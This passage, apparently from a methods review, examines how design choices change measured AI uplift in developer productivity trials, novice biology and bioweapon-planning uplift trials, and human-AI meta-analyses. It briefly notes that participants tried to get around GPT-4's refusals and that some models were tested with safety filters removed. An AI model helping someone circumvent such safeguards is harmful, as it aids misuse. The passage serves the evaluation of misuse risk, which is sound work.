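We can't tell these explanations apart from the data because everything changed at once. Nobody in the follow-up used the older tools or got the original $150 an hour. METR could in principle have assigned some tasks at random to early-2025 tools, which would have isolated the effect of newer ones, but developers who dislike working without AI might not have been much happier with the older tools.

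Changes in how developers pick tasks also complicate comparisons over time. Cunningham (2025) notes that developers in the first trial mostly weren't using AI when they picked their tasks, while developers in later trials would be. As with the researcher who used AI to build a website, uplift can be much larger on new tasks than on old ones. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) model this difference in *Formal Uplift*. The first trial came close to measuring uplift on old tasks. The follow-up measured something between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones, and it left out some of the new tasks that people most wanted AI for.

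### What METR might do instead

METR lists six ways to continue, most of which would ease one problem but create another. Developers might agree to work without AI if the experiments were shorter and more intensive, perhaps with higher pay. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce withholding, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI and give a less precise estimate from the same number of developers.

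METR's remaining options are to test agents on their own, study records of real work, or use questionnaires, none of which requires anyone to give up AI. METR has since asked about speed and value separately in its usage survey. Its *Notes* page, which carries its rougher research updates, lists work on transcripts and on public records of scientific discoveries but no new trial with developers, although METR publishes its main results elsewhere.

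One of those updates is based on code records. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents must have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. He adds that others at METR disagree.

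The 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt that assumption about the value of a line of code. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour they had forecast the work would take by hand. That increase could be chance (p = 0.16), but a study that counted lines of code might have reported a large gain from AI, even though these developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use it.

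## Novices, language models and laboratory biology

Participants in a 2025 trial of laboratory biology had almost no experience of the work and eight weeks to learn it, whereas the developers in METR's trials had worked on their projects for years. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 5.2% of participants with language models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Studies that scored written answers and used models from about the same time found much larger gains.

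### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners acquire laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and invited them to 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got safety training but no technical help. Three of their five tasks made up the "core sequence" of cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus.

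The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off. The other 76 could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools and messaging. Four of these 76 later reported using AI occasionally. Scorers did not know which group the work came from.

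The main endpoint, the outcome a trial is set up to compare, was completing all three core tasks. The researchers registered it before the trial began, so they could not have picked it to suit the results.

### Four people against five

The two percentages represent four of the 77 people with language models and five of the 76 without. If two more people with language models had finished, the headline result would have favored AI.

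A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Power is low when few people reach the endpoint, even if many take part. Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. About 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. Outside forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also far more than actually finished.

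Only five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 people with language models would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. That is 17% of the language model group, or 2.6 times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing and 73% power to detect a tripling. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 350 people per group for 90% power to detect a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%.

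The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The result looks more reassuring in percentage points, where the interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 and a gain of more than about 7 points is unlikely. But a gain of 7 points would still double the number of novices who finish, which might matter a lot to someone worried about misuse.

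### Where the pass mark falls

The researchers also set a milestone, or partial success, for each task. The table shows how many people reached each milestone, calculated from the published percentages and ratios.

| Endpoint | With language models (77) | Internet only (76) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 |
| Cell culture: milestone | 58 | 49 |
| Cell culture: success | 53 | 42 |
| Molecular cloning: milestone | 22 | 18 |
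| Molecular cloning: success | 12 | 14 |
| Virus production: milestone | 10 | 10 |
| Virus production: success | 14 | 9 |
| RNA measurement: milestone | 14 | 7 |
| RNA measurement: success | 8 | 5 |

On molecular cloning, the AI group was ahead at the milestone but behind at full success. On virus production, the groups tied at the milestone and the AI group was ahead at full success. Chance could explain any of these differences, but a different pass mark could easily have changed the direction of a reported result.

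More people succeeded at virus production than reached its milestone. The two used different measurements, and the researchers had also lowered the pass mark for success to a fifth of its original level after the laboratory work ended, because the supplies they had provided made the original level unrealistic. They didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have made the change to favor one group, but it may have affected how many people completed the core sequence.

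The cell culture results show how a significance threshold can affect a conclusion. The AI group's advantage had a p-value of 0.059 among all 153 participants, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and 0.025 among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. The abstract reports no significant difference in the success rate of individual tasks, while the discussion says that access to language models "did improve cell culture performance".

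The first analysis counts people who dropped out as failures, and the second leaves them out. Leaving them out can bias the comparison, as with the tasks that METR's developers abandoned, though here the two groups had similar numbers of dropouts (13 and 12). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test would roughly double the second p-value to 0.05, before any correction for testing several tasks. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average (p = 0.02), so a real benefit on this task seems likely, but the evidence isn't strong.

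Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the control group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a small early lead can reappear in the later steps.

### The pooled estimate

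Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all.

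This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers decided on the analysis after the trial and there are many reasonable ways to combine five tasks. The four statistical models they tried gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

The estimate also measures success at a typical task, which is much easier than completing three specific ones. The first task, measuring small volumes of liquid, was not part of the core sequence. That task and cell culture accounted for 217 of the 279 successes across the five tasks. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the statistical model gives 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The model shows a small benefit instead of a small harm because it uses results from the separate tasks as well as from the nine people who finished all three.

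The researchers did not choose the five tasks at random from all laboratory work. Participants decided which tasks to attempt and when, except that they had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. A statistical model can adjust for some of this, but it can't show how AI would affect tasks that nobody tested.

The pooled result makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models in this way. The estimate of 1.4-fold uplift is a reasonable best guess but has not been confirmed.

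### Scoring answers on paper

Most earlier trials asked people to write down what they would do. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy, completeness and innovation.

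GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 points among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant. A footnote adds that the difference would have been significant if the team had tested only total accuracy. (It doesn't say whether this applies to the biologists, the students or both.)

OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people. It corrected for the number of comparisons because someone who runs many tests will probably find a "significant" result by chance. Correcting for all 50 combinations would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.001. A test with a 64% chance of detecting an effect at the original threshold would have only about a 14% chance at the lower one.

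The correction would have been largely unnecessary if the team had planned from the start to judge GPT-4 on total accuracy. But picking total accuracy afterwards because it gave a significant result would have been cherry-picking. OpenAI doesn't say that it had named a main measure in advance. It does say that a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm in this kind of test, which is an argument against automatically applying a very strict threshold.

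OpenAI also counted answers that scored at least 8 out of 10, the threshold it set for increased concern. GPT-4 raised the number of such answers on almost every task, but not by a statistically significant amount. In principle, only a 10 meant that someone had completed the step successfully. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks, so a pass mark of 10 would have given OpenAI the same problem with rare successes that Hong and colleagues had.

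The difference between biologists and students is hard to interpret because the biologists used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. OpenAI did not publish the tasks or the scoring rubric because they could help an attacker. This is sensible, but outsiders can't judge whether an extra point reflects a trivial detail or a crucial step.

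The GPT-4 trial could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged, so it did not establish that the additional risk was negligible. A news summary, *Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search*, nevertheless reported the result as "negligible additional risk".

Anthropic's trials gave participants more time, up to two days, to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The same page lists no human uplift trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, so it apparently leaves out OpenAI's 2024 trial.

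Participants with Claude 4 models received "much higher scores" and made far fewer critical errors, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. A trial with ten people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. Small trials also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only unusually large differences reach statistical significance. The gain may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

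### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without science degrees answered most of the written questions, alternating between using AI and only the internet. Another 47 people had technical backgrounds, and most of them did a single coding task under one of these conditions. The time limit was 90 minutes for many questions and 13 hours for the longest task.

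According to the abstract, novices with language models were "4.16× more accurate" (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4. The two ratios can differ much more when success is common. If half the answers had been right without AI, the same odds ratio would mean 81% accuracy with AI, only 1.6 times as high.

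The scoring can also make a moderate improvement look very large. On several sets, people had to select every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the answer wrong. Suppose a question has five statements, and a novice judges each one correctly 55% of the time without AI and 77% of the time with it. If mistakes are independent, she gets the whole question right 5% of the time without AI and 27% of the time with it. Her accuracy with AI is 1.4 times as high per statement but more than 5 times as high per question. On one of the virology sets, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. They also did better with AI under a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, so the benefit doesn't come from the scoring alone.

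Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that experts also took. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

AI helped on every set except the 13-hour task, where people scored 53% with AI and 58% without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. They suggest that this removed much of AI's benefit because participants no longer had to find the right source. That is plausible, but only about 15 people did the task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

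### Length, endpoints and training

| Trial | Time allowed | Endpoint | Control condition | Scoring | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | 39 four-hour sessions | Three completed laboratory tasks | Internet without AI | Pass or fail on laboratory measurements | 5.2%, compared with 6.6% without AI |
| OpenAI | 5 hours | Five written answers | Internet without AI | 1 to 10, with an unpublished rubric | +0.88 points for biologists, +0.25 for students; not significant after correction |
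| Anthropic | Up to 2 days | A written plan | Basic internet resources | Detailed rubric | "Much higher scores" |
| Zhang | 90 minutes to 13 hours per task | Written answers and code | Internet without AI | Often all or nothing | About 17% correct, compared with 5% without AI |

The Hong and Zhang studies used many of the same models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so the models probably don't explain much of the gap between their results. The type of task probably matters most, because someone can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a form but has to carry out a laboratory task by hand. Participants in both groups of the Hong study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps.

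The length of a study can change the measured uplift even when the AI's benefit stays the same. Suppose a novice who hasn't yet finished a task has a 10% chance of finishing it each week without AI and a 15% chance with it.

| Length of study | Finished without AI | Finished with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 8 weeks | 57% | 73% | 16 points |
| 30 weeks | 96% | 99% | 3 points |

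With 75 people in each group, a team would find a significant benefit about a quarter of the time if it stopped the study after one week and two-thirds of the time if it stopped after eight. After 30 weeks, almost everyone would have finished, so the team might conclude that AI makes no difference even though it had saved people weeks of work. Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in cell culture, where half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31 and half of the internet group by about day 45. On the harder tasks, most people had not succeeded when the study ended, so a longer trial might have shown a larger benefit or no benefit.

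When few people finish an experiment, counting the intermediate steps they complete makes an effect of AI easier to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that recorded which segments of an experiment people completed. An effect measured this way is harder to interpret, because a beginner who gets further before failing may be close to success or may have reached a problem that AI can't help with.

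Training in how to use AI might matter too. All of Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of general training before random assignment, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though models can use images to troubleshoot experiments. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts. Even so, the best model working alone often outscored novices with access to several models, so the novices were probably not getting all the help the models could give.

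None of these trials randomly assigned people to more or less training, so the effect of training is unknown. Hong and colleagues report that heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, and take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong link is still possible. Heavy users might also have been the people struggling most.

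### Two readings of a null result

A null result can mean that AI gave no meaningful help or that the trial had little chance of detecting the help it gave. To conclude that AI gave no meaningful help, researchers need more than a p-value above 0.05. They have to decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying, and then get an interval for the effect that excludes it. Hong and colleagues' result makes a tripling of the completion rate unlikely but not a doubling, so it is reassuring only if a doubling would not be worrying.

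They would also have to show that their trial could detect useful help, for example by adding a third group that could consult an experienced biologist. If even that group rarely finished, a null result for AI would be weak evidence about whether AI helps. If that group did much better than the internet group and people with AI did not, the null result would be far more convincing. It would still apply to ordinary novices rather than the most capable users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

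The second reading, that the trial missed a real effect, also needs evidence, because people can say this about any null result. Low power makes a missed effect possible but isn't evidence of one. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the faster progress on cell culture and the pooled estimate suggest some benefit. The molecular cloning results suggest otherwise. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and although people with AI submitted their first requests sooner, they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. On that task, a larger trial with the same models might have confirmed that they didn't help. To show that the original trial missed a real effect, researchers would need a new trial with more participants or more time, and with the partial endpoints chosen in advance.

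Developers sometimes have to decide how to release a model before anyone can run such a trial. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a report on the models' safety tests, says the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with them. Under this rule, an inconclusive trial leads to more caution, whereas a rule requiring statistically significant uplift would have allowed release without the stricter safeguards.

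## What the cases share, and why one confidence interval is too narrow

In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, people with AI were slightly less likely to finish all three core tasks but about 14 percentage points more likely to succeed at cell culture. The table compares this with other cases in which a study's design may have changed the result. Changes are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

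| What varied | Study | Type of comparison | Effect under each version | Sign changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What fact-checkers saw | Jain | Groups in one experiment | −2 (debate) to +6 (evidence) | Yes |
| Fact-checkers' experience | Jain | Two waves | +6, then no detectable benefit | No |
| Interface, demonstration and required use | Goh; Everett | Two trials | +2, then +7 to +10 | No |
| AI-first or answer-first, MRI scans | Cabitza | Same radiologists | +8 or +1 | No |
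| Direct to Llama or answer first | Chang | Random assignment | +8 or +12 | No |
| Visible timer | Swaroop | Groups in one experiment | +11 without, +23 with | No |
| Description of a sham AI | Kloft | Random assignment | No clear difference | No |
| Question about speed or value | METR survey | Same respondents | 3x or 1.4x to 2x | No |
| What judges had without the debate | Parrish; Khan | Separate studies | −3 or +28 | Yes |
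| Tools, developers, tasks and pay | METR trials | Two trials | 19% slower, then 18% faster | Yes |
| Tasks that counted as success | Hong | Same participants | −1 or +14 | Yes |

Four rows have results on both sides of zero, but none has both a clear benefit and a clear harm. For example, the 3-point loss in Parrish and colleagues' debates and the 18% time saving in METR's follow-up could each be due to chance.

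When researchers randomly assign people to two versions of a study, any difference beyond chance comes from the versions, but when two trials a year apart disagree, anything that changed in that year could be the reason. The largest changes in the table come from comparing separate studies. In the randomized comparisons, results differed by only a few points when the order of stages varied, which could be chance, and showed no clear difference when the description of the AI varied.

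The best causal evidence is about people's behavior. Over-reliance on suggestions shown with the alien puzzles rose from 41% to 59% under a timer, and the recommendations in Benk and Miller's study lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present. Showing that such changes affect uplift takes far more people. If a team splits 400 participants evenly between two designs, each estimate of uplift rests on 200 people and has twice the variance it would have with all 400. The difference between the two estimates has four times the variance, so the team would need 1,600 people to measure it as precisely as it could measure uplift under one design with 400.

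### How a design choice changes uplift

Some design choices change what people do with the AI's output, which affects only the score with the AI. Adding reasoning and a verdict to the evidence made Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Other choices change the unaided score. The judges in Khan and colleagues' comparison condition had neither the story nor any quotations from it, so their scores had a lot of room to improve with a debate.

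The averages also depend on who takes part and what they work on. METR's developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and Bowman and colleagues picked exam questions that the model probably knew and the participants probably didn't. Researchers also decide what earns points. When Shi and colleagues' scoring program dropped a quarter of the unaided answers on one set of questions, the AI looked more helpful, even though nobody had answered differently.

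A single design choice can have several of these effects. The timer in the alien puzzles increased over-reliance on AI, but it hurt people without AI more than people with it, so measured uplift went up.

### Where the cases disagree

The same design choice doesn't always change results in the same direction. Making people answer before they saw the AI's advice reduced over-reliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. But radiologists were 7 points less accurate when they answered first than when they saw the AI's answer from the start. For doctors who used GPT-4, the order made no clear difference to total scores. Showing confidence figures seemed to help people choose meals but gave fact-checkers no clear benefit. Time pressure raised uplift in one of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments and lowered it slightly in the other.

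Chance probably explains some of these disagreements. Others probably depend on whether people were accepting too much bad advice or ignoring too much good advice. Readers therefore can't correct a published result by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each design choice.

### Many teams, one question

Social scientists have measured how much results depend on study design by asking many teams to design their own tests of the same hypothesis, then randomly assigning participants from one pool to the different designs. The variation in true effects between designs is called design heterogeneity.

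In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) had 15 teams design studies of five questions, such as whether negotiators lose trust in someone who makes an extreme first offer. The teams produced up to 13 designs for each question. They didn't see one another's work, and the organizers didn't tell them what the original researchers had found. The studies had more than 15,000 participants over two rounds.

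Landy and colleagues found that, for four of the five hypotheses, different designs produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. They measured most effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Even the hypothesis with the narrowest spread had estimates from −0.37 to 0.26. In the first round, chance could account for 1% to 24% of the variation in results, depending on the hypothesis. No team was especially good at producing large effects.

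In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested one question, whether competition affects moral behavior, with many more designs. Ninety-five teams proposed experiments, and the organizers picked 50 at random. Of those 50 teams, 45 delivered working software. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, about 400 to each.

The designs were all reasonable but had little in common. In one, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, so they could cheat. Those in the competition condition also won a bonus if they reported a higher score than an opponent. In another, people positioned sliders on a screen, with or without a prize for the best of 25, and then decided how much money to give to charity.

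On average, competition made behavior slightly worse (effect −0.09, interval −0.14 to −0.03). Seven designs showed a harmful effect with a p-value below 0.05, two showed a beneficial one, and 36 showed neither. The standard deviation of the true effects across designs (τ) was 0.17. If the true effects follow a normal curve, competition would improve behavior in about 30% of such designs.

Huber and colleagues calculate that a single randomly chosen design would, 95% of the time, give an estimate between −0.48 and 0.31. With unlimited participants, the range would still be −0.42 to 0.25.

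They also tried to explain the variation by classifying the designs according to the kind of moral behavior, whether winning paid money, and whether behaving badly helped people win. Together these features explained only 3% to 6% of the heterogeneity. In four designs, people may have dropped out at different rates in the two conditions, which could have inflated the spread a little. But every experiment ran online with paid participants from one website, so a wider range of settings might have produced more variation.

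The variation is partly predictable, though. Landy and colleagues asked other scientists to forecast each design's result from its materials. The forecasts correlated with the results, even among designs that tested the same hypothesis.

### How large design heterogeneity is

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalyzed both projects. They use a measure called H, the factor by which heterogeneity increases a study's standard error:

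H = √(SE² + τ²) / SE

H is 1 if true effects don't vary between designs. The 11 estimates of H for design ranged from 1.92 to 10.44, with a median of 3.36.

If H is 2 and an AI makes no difference on average across all reasonable designs, a study with the usual 5% threshold would still find a "significant" benefit or harm about a third of the time. The effect might be real under the design the team used, but it would be misleading about whether the AI helps in general.

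Ten of the 11 estimates come from Landy and colleagues' project and the other from Huber and colleagues'. Neither project studied AI, so the estimates are good evidence that design can matter a great deal but weak evidence about how much it matters in uplift studies. Holzmeister and colleagues say that doubling the standard error would be a conservative correction, but that it is too early to recommend a specific multiplier.

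Results varied much less between groups of participants, with a median H of 1.08 across 70 estimates. Many of those participants were university students in Western countries. Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and colleagues, in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, reply that this result depends on which people researchers sample. This matters for uplift studies, where participants range from first-year students to specialist doctors.

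### From a confidence interval to a prediction interval

Suppose a study finds an uplift of 10 points with a standard error of 3. The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 3, or 4 to 16. To see what this leaves out, we can write the estimate as

estimate = μ + u + e

Here μ is the average true uplift over all reasonable designs, u is the difference between this design's true uplift and that average, and e is sampling error. The confidence interval accounts only for e.

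Suppose that true uplift varies between designs with a standard deviation τ of 8 points. If u and e are independent, their variances add to 3² + 8² = 73. The square root is about 8.5, so the range is 10 ± 1.96 × 8.5, or about −7 to 27 points.

This is the standard formula for a prediction interval. It gives the range for a new design if the 10 points is an average over several designs, with a standard error of 3. Most teams have run only one design, which might be unusual. For them, −7 to 27 is the range for the average across designs, μ. To predict uplift under one other design, they have to count τ² twice, once for their own design and once for the new one, which gives a range of −13 to 33.

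| What a team with one design wants to know | Variance | Range | With four times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift under its own design | SE² | 4 to 16 | 7 to 13 |
| Average uplift over reasonable designs | SE² + τ² | −7 to 27 | −6 to 26 |
| Uplift under one other design | SE² + 2τ² | −13 to 33 | −12 to 32 |

Recruiting four times as many participants would halve the width of the confidence interval. The other two ranges would barely change, because more participants in the same design provide no information about other designs.

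H would be confusing here because it is 2.8 in the original study and 5.4 in the larger one, even though true uplift varies between designs by the same amount in both. This is a good reason not to multiply every study's standard error by the same number.

The 8-point figure in the example is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. Multiplying Huber and colleagues' τ of 0.17 by the standard deviation of individual scores gives a rough idea of realistic values. If people either pass or fail and about half of them pass, that standard deviation is 50 points, and τ is about 8. If each person's score is an average over many questions, the standard deviation might be 15 points, and τ would be about 2.5. With that τ, the range for average uplift would be 2 to 18, which is wider than the confidence interval but still above zero.

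Researchers can't estimate τ from a study with one design, so they have to take a value from elsewhere. They also have to decide which designs count as reasonable. The interval will be too wide if they include designs that nobody would use, and too narrow if they include only small variations on their own design.

### What meta-analyses of human-AI work found

A meta-analysis can show how much results vary across studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

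People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. The results varied a great deal, and chance accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the first comparison and about 2% in the second. The rest combines the effects of differences in design, tasks, people and AI systems, so we can't use it to measure design heterogeneity.

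On average, the combination of people and AI beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. The combination also did worse on tasks that required choosing between options than on those that required creating something. Whether the AI gave explanations or confidence figures made no detectable difference.

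Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of the task with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI across several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 14 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 9 points |

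Uplift was larger for the hotel reviews, but only the bird task showed complementarity, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone. A team that tested only the hotel reviews could have recommended replacing people with the AI, while a team that tested only the bird task could have recommended keeping both.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. The update covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is based on much less evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone. Again, chance explained only 6% to 7% of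 the variation.

People gained more when the AI explained its answers, a difference the 2024 analysis had not found. They also gained more when people and AI divided the work between them. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tended to gain less than other participants, which matters because many uplift studies recruit them. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and studies that differ in one of these respects usually differ in others too.

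The average gain may also be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are impressive. The automated process could also have made mistakes. When a separate AI agent rechecked 30 decisions about which papers to include, it agreed with 83% of them and disagreed only when it couldn't open the full paper.

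The 2024 results might have been different if more of the experiments had given participants feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the same experiments and finds that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. In those conditions, people with AI did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (0.12), while without feedback they did slightly worse (−0.17). Either result could be due to chance, and the evidence that they differ is tentative. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference.

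### Choosing a design in pilot studies

Teams often try several designs in small pilot studies and then run the most promising one. Holzmeister and colleagues use the term "design hacking" for choosing whichever design is most likely to give a significant result. Even a team with good intentions will usually report a headline figure that is higher than its AI's average across the designs it tried.

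Suppose a team pilots five designs. True uplift averages 10 points across all reasonable designs, with a standard deviation of 8, and each pilot has a standard error of 6. The pilot results then have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. The highest of five values from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest pilot result will average about 22 points.

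Differences between designs make up 64% of the variance in the pilot results, so about 7 points of this 12-point lead are real and about 4 are luck (the figures are rounded). If the team tests the winning design on new people, it will find an uplift of about 17 points on average. Preregistering the main study wouldn't change this, because the team had already chosen the design. The 17-point figure is correct for that design but overstates the typical benefit of the AI by about 7 points.

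Reporting the result from the design with the highest uplift can be reasonable or misleading, depending on what differed between the designs. A company that tries five interfaces and sells the best one should report the uplift from that one. A misuse study that looks for the highest uplift should also search for the arrangement that produces it. But if a design had the highest uplift because it kept the control group from searching the web, customers whose staff can search the web won't get the same benefit.

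Selection may also have affected the fact-checking results. Jain and colleagues compared nine versions of their assistant and carried forward the one that showed evidence, which had a 6-point lead over unassisted raters. By a rough calculation from the p-value of that lead, chance would have put the best version about 3 points above the average if all nine had been equally good. So some of the evidence version's advantage would probably have disappeared in a later test, even if the raters had gained no experience in the meantime.

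Researchers can also tune one side of a comparison more than the other. Goh and colleagues refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, but left the doctors to write their own.

Few papers describe the designs that their authors tried and dropped, so it is hard to know how common selection is. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports reading hundreds of experimental papers in the field and finding very little preregistration, many small samples, and public data for fewer than 10% of the papers. This is one reader's impression, and the papers he read may not be typical, because he was looking for ideas to use in financial services. But if he is roughly right, readers usually cannot check how a team arrived at its design.

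### One true uplift, or many

Some people would say that an AI has one true uplift, which a flawed study measures inaccurately. Others would say that uplift is a property of a particular combination of people, task, interface and AI, so each study can be accurate for the combination it tested.

Errors do sometimes distort results, as when Shi and colleagues' scoring program dropped answers. A team should fix such an error rather than widen the interval to include its result, as if it came from another reasonable design.

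However, many differences between studies reflect real differences in the effect of AI, not errors. A hospital that pays for a medical reference service will probably gain less from a chatbot than one that doesn't, so no single figure is the true gain for both.

Flawed designs probably don't explain most of the variation in the many-designs projects. If they did, the better designs should give similar results. Huber and colleagues asked teams to rate the quality of other teams' designs, and the ratings explained almost none of the variation in effects. The evidence of heterogeneity was weaker among the better-rated half of the designs, but a test with half as many designs is also less able to detect it. Landy and colleagues got similar overall results after leaving out the 18 of 64 sets of materials that outside scientists had rated lowest. Better-rated materials did tend to give larger effects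 in the predicted direction, so quality had some influence.

This supports the view that uplift depends on the arrangement. Taken to its limit, though, that view would make every study useless, because nobody will repeat a study's exact arrangement. In practice, people have a particular use in mind. Once a hospital has specified its doctors, patients, software and time per case, there is one average uplift for that use, and differences between a study and the hospital are a source of error in estimating it.

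Holzmeister and colleagues argue that researchers have no good reason to care more about one design than about all the equally justifiable ones. This makes sense for someone testing a general claim, such as "chatbots improve medical diagnosis." But a hospital doesn't need the average over all designs, and a single study that closely matches its own conditions could be more useful to it than a large meta-analysis.

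### Effects that survive many designs

A result from one design can carry over to others. Two of Landy and colleagues' five hypotheses held up on average across all the designs, in both rounds. People trusted negotiators less after an extreme first offer, with an effect of 0.82 over the two rounds (interval 0.55 to 1.08). They also morally approved of people who kept working when they no longer needed the money, with an effect of 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39).

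An effect can be present on average but absent or reversed in some designs. The first-round result for extreme offers was 1.04, and its interval implies that true effects varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.8. If those effects are normally distributed, roughly one reasonable design in ten would show no loss of trust, or even a gain.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, both in experiments with older systems and in an almost entirely different set of experiments with generative AI. In both sets, they did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

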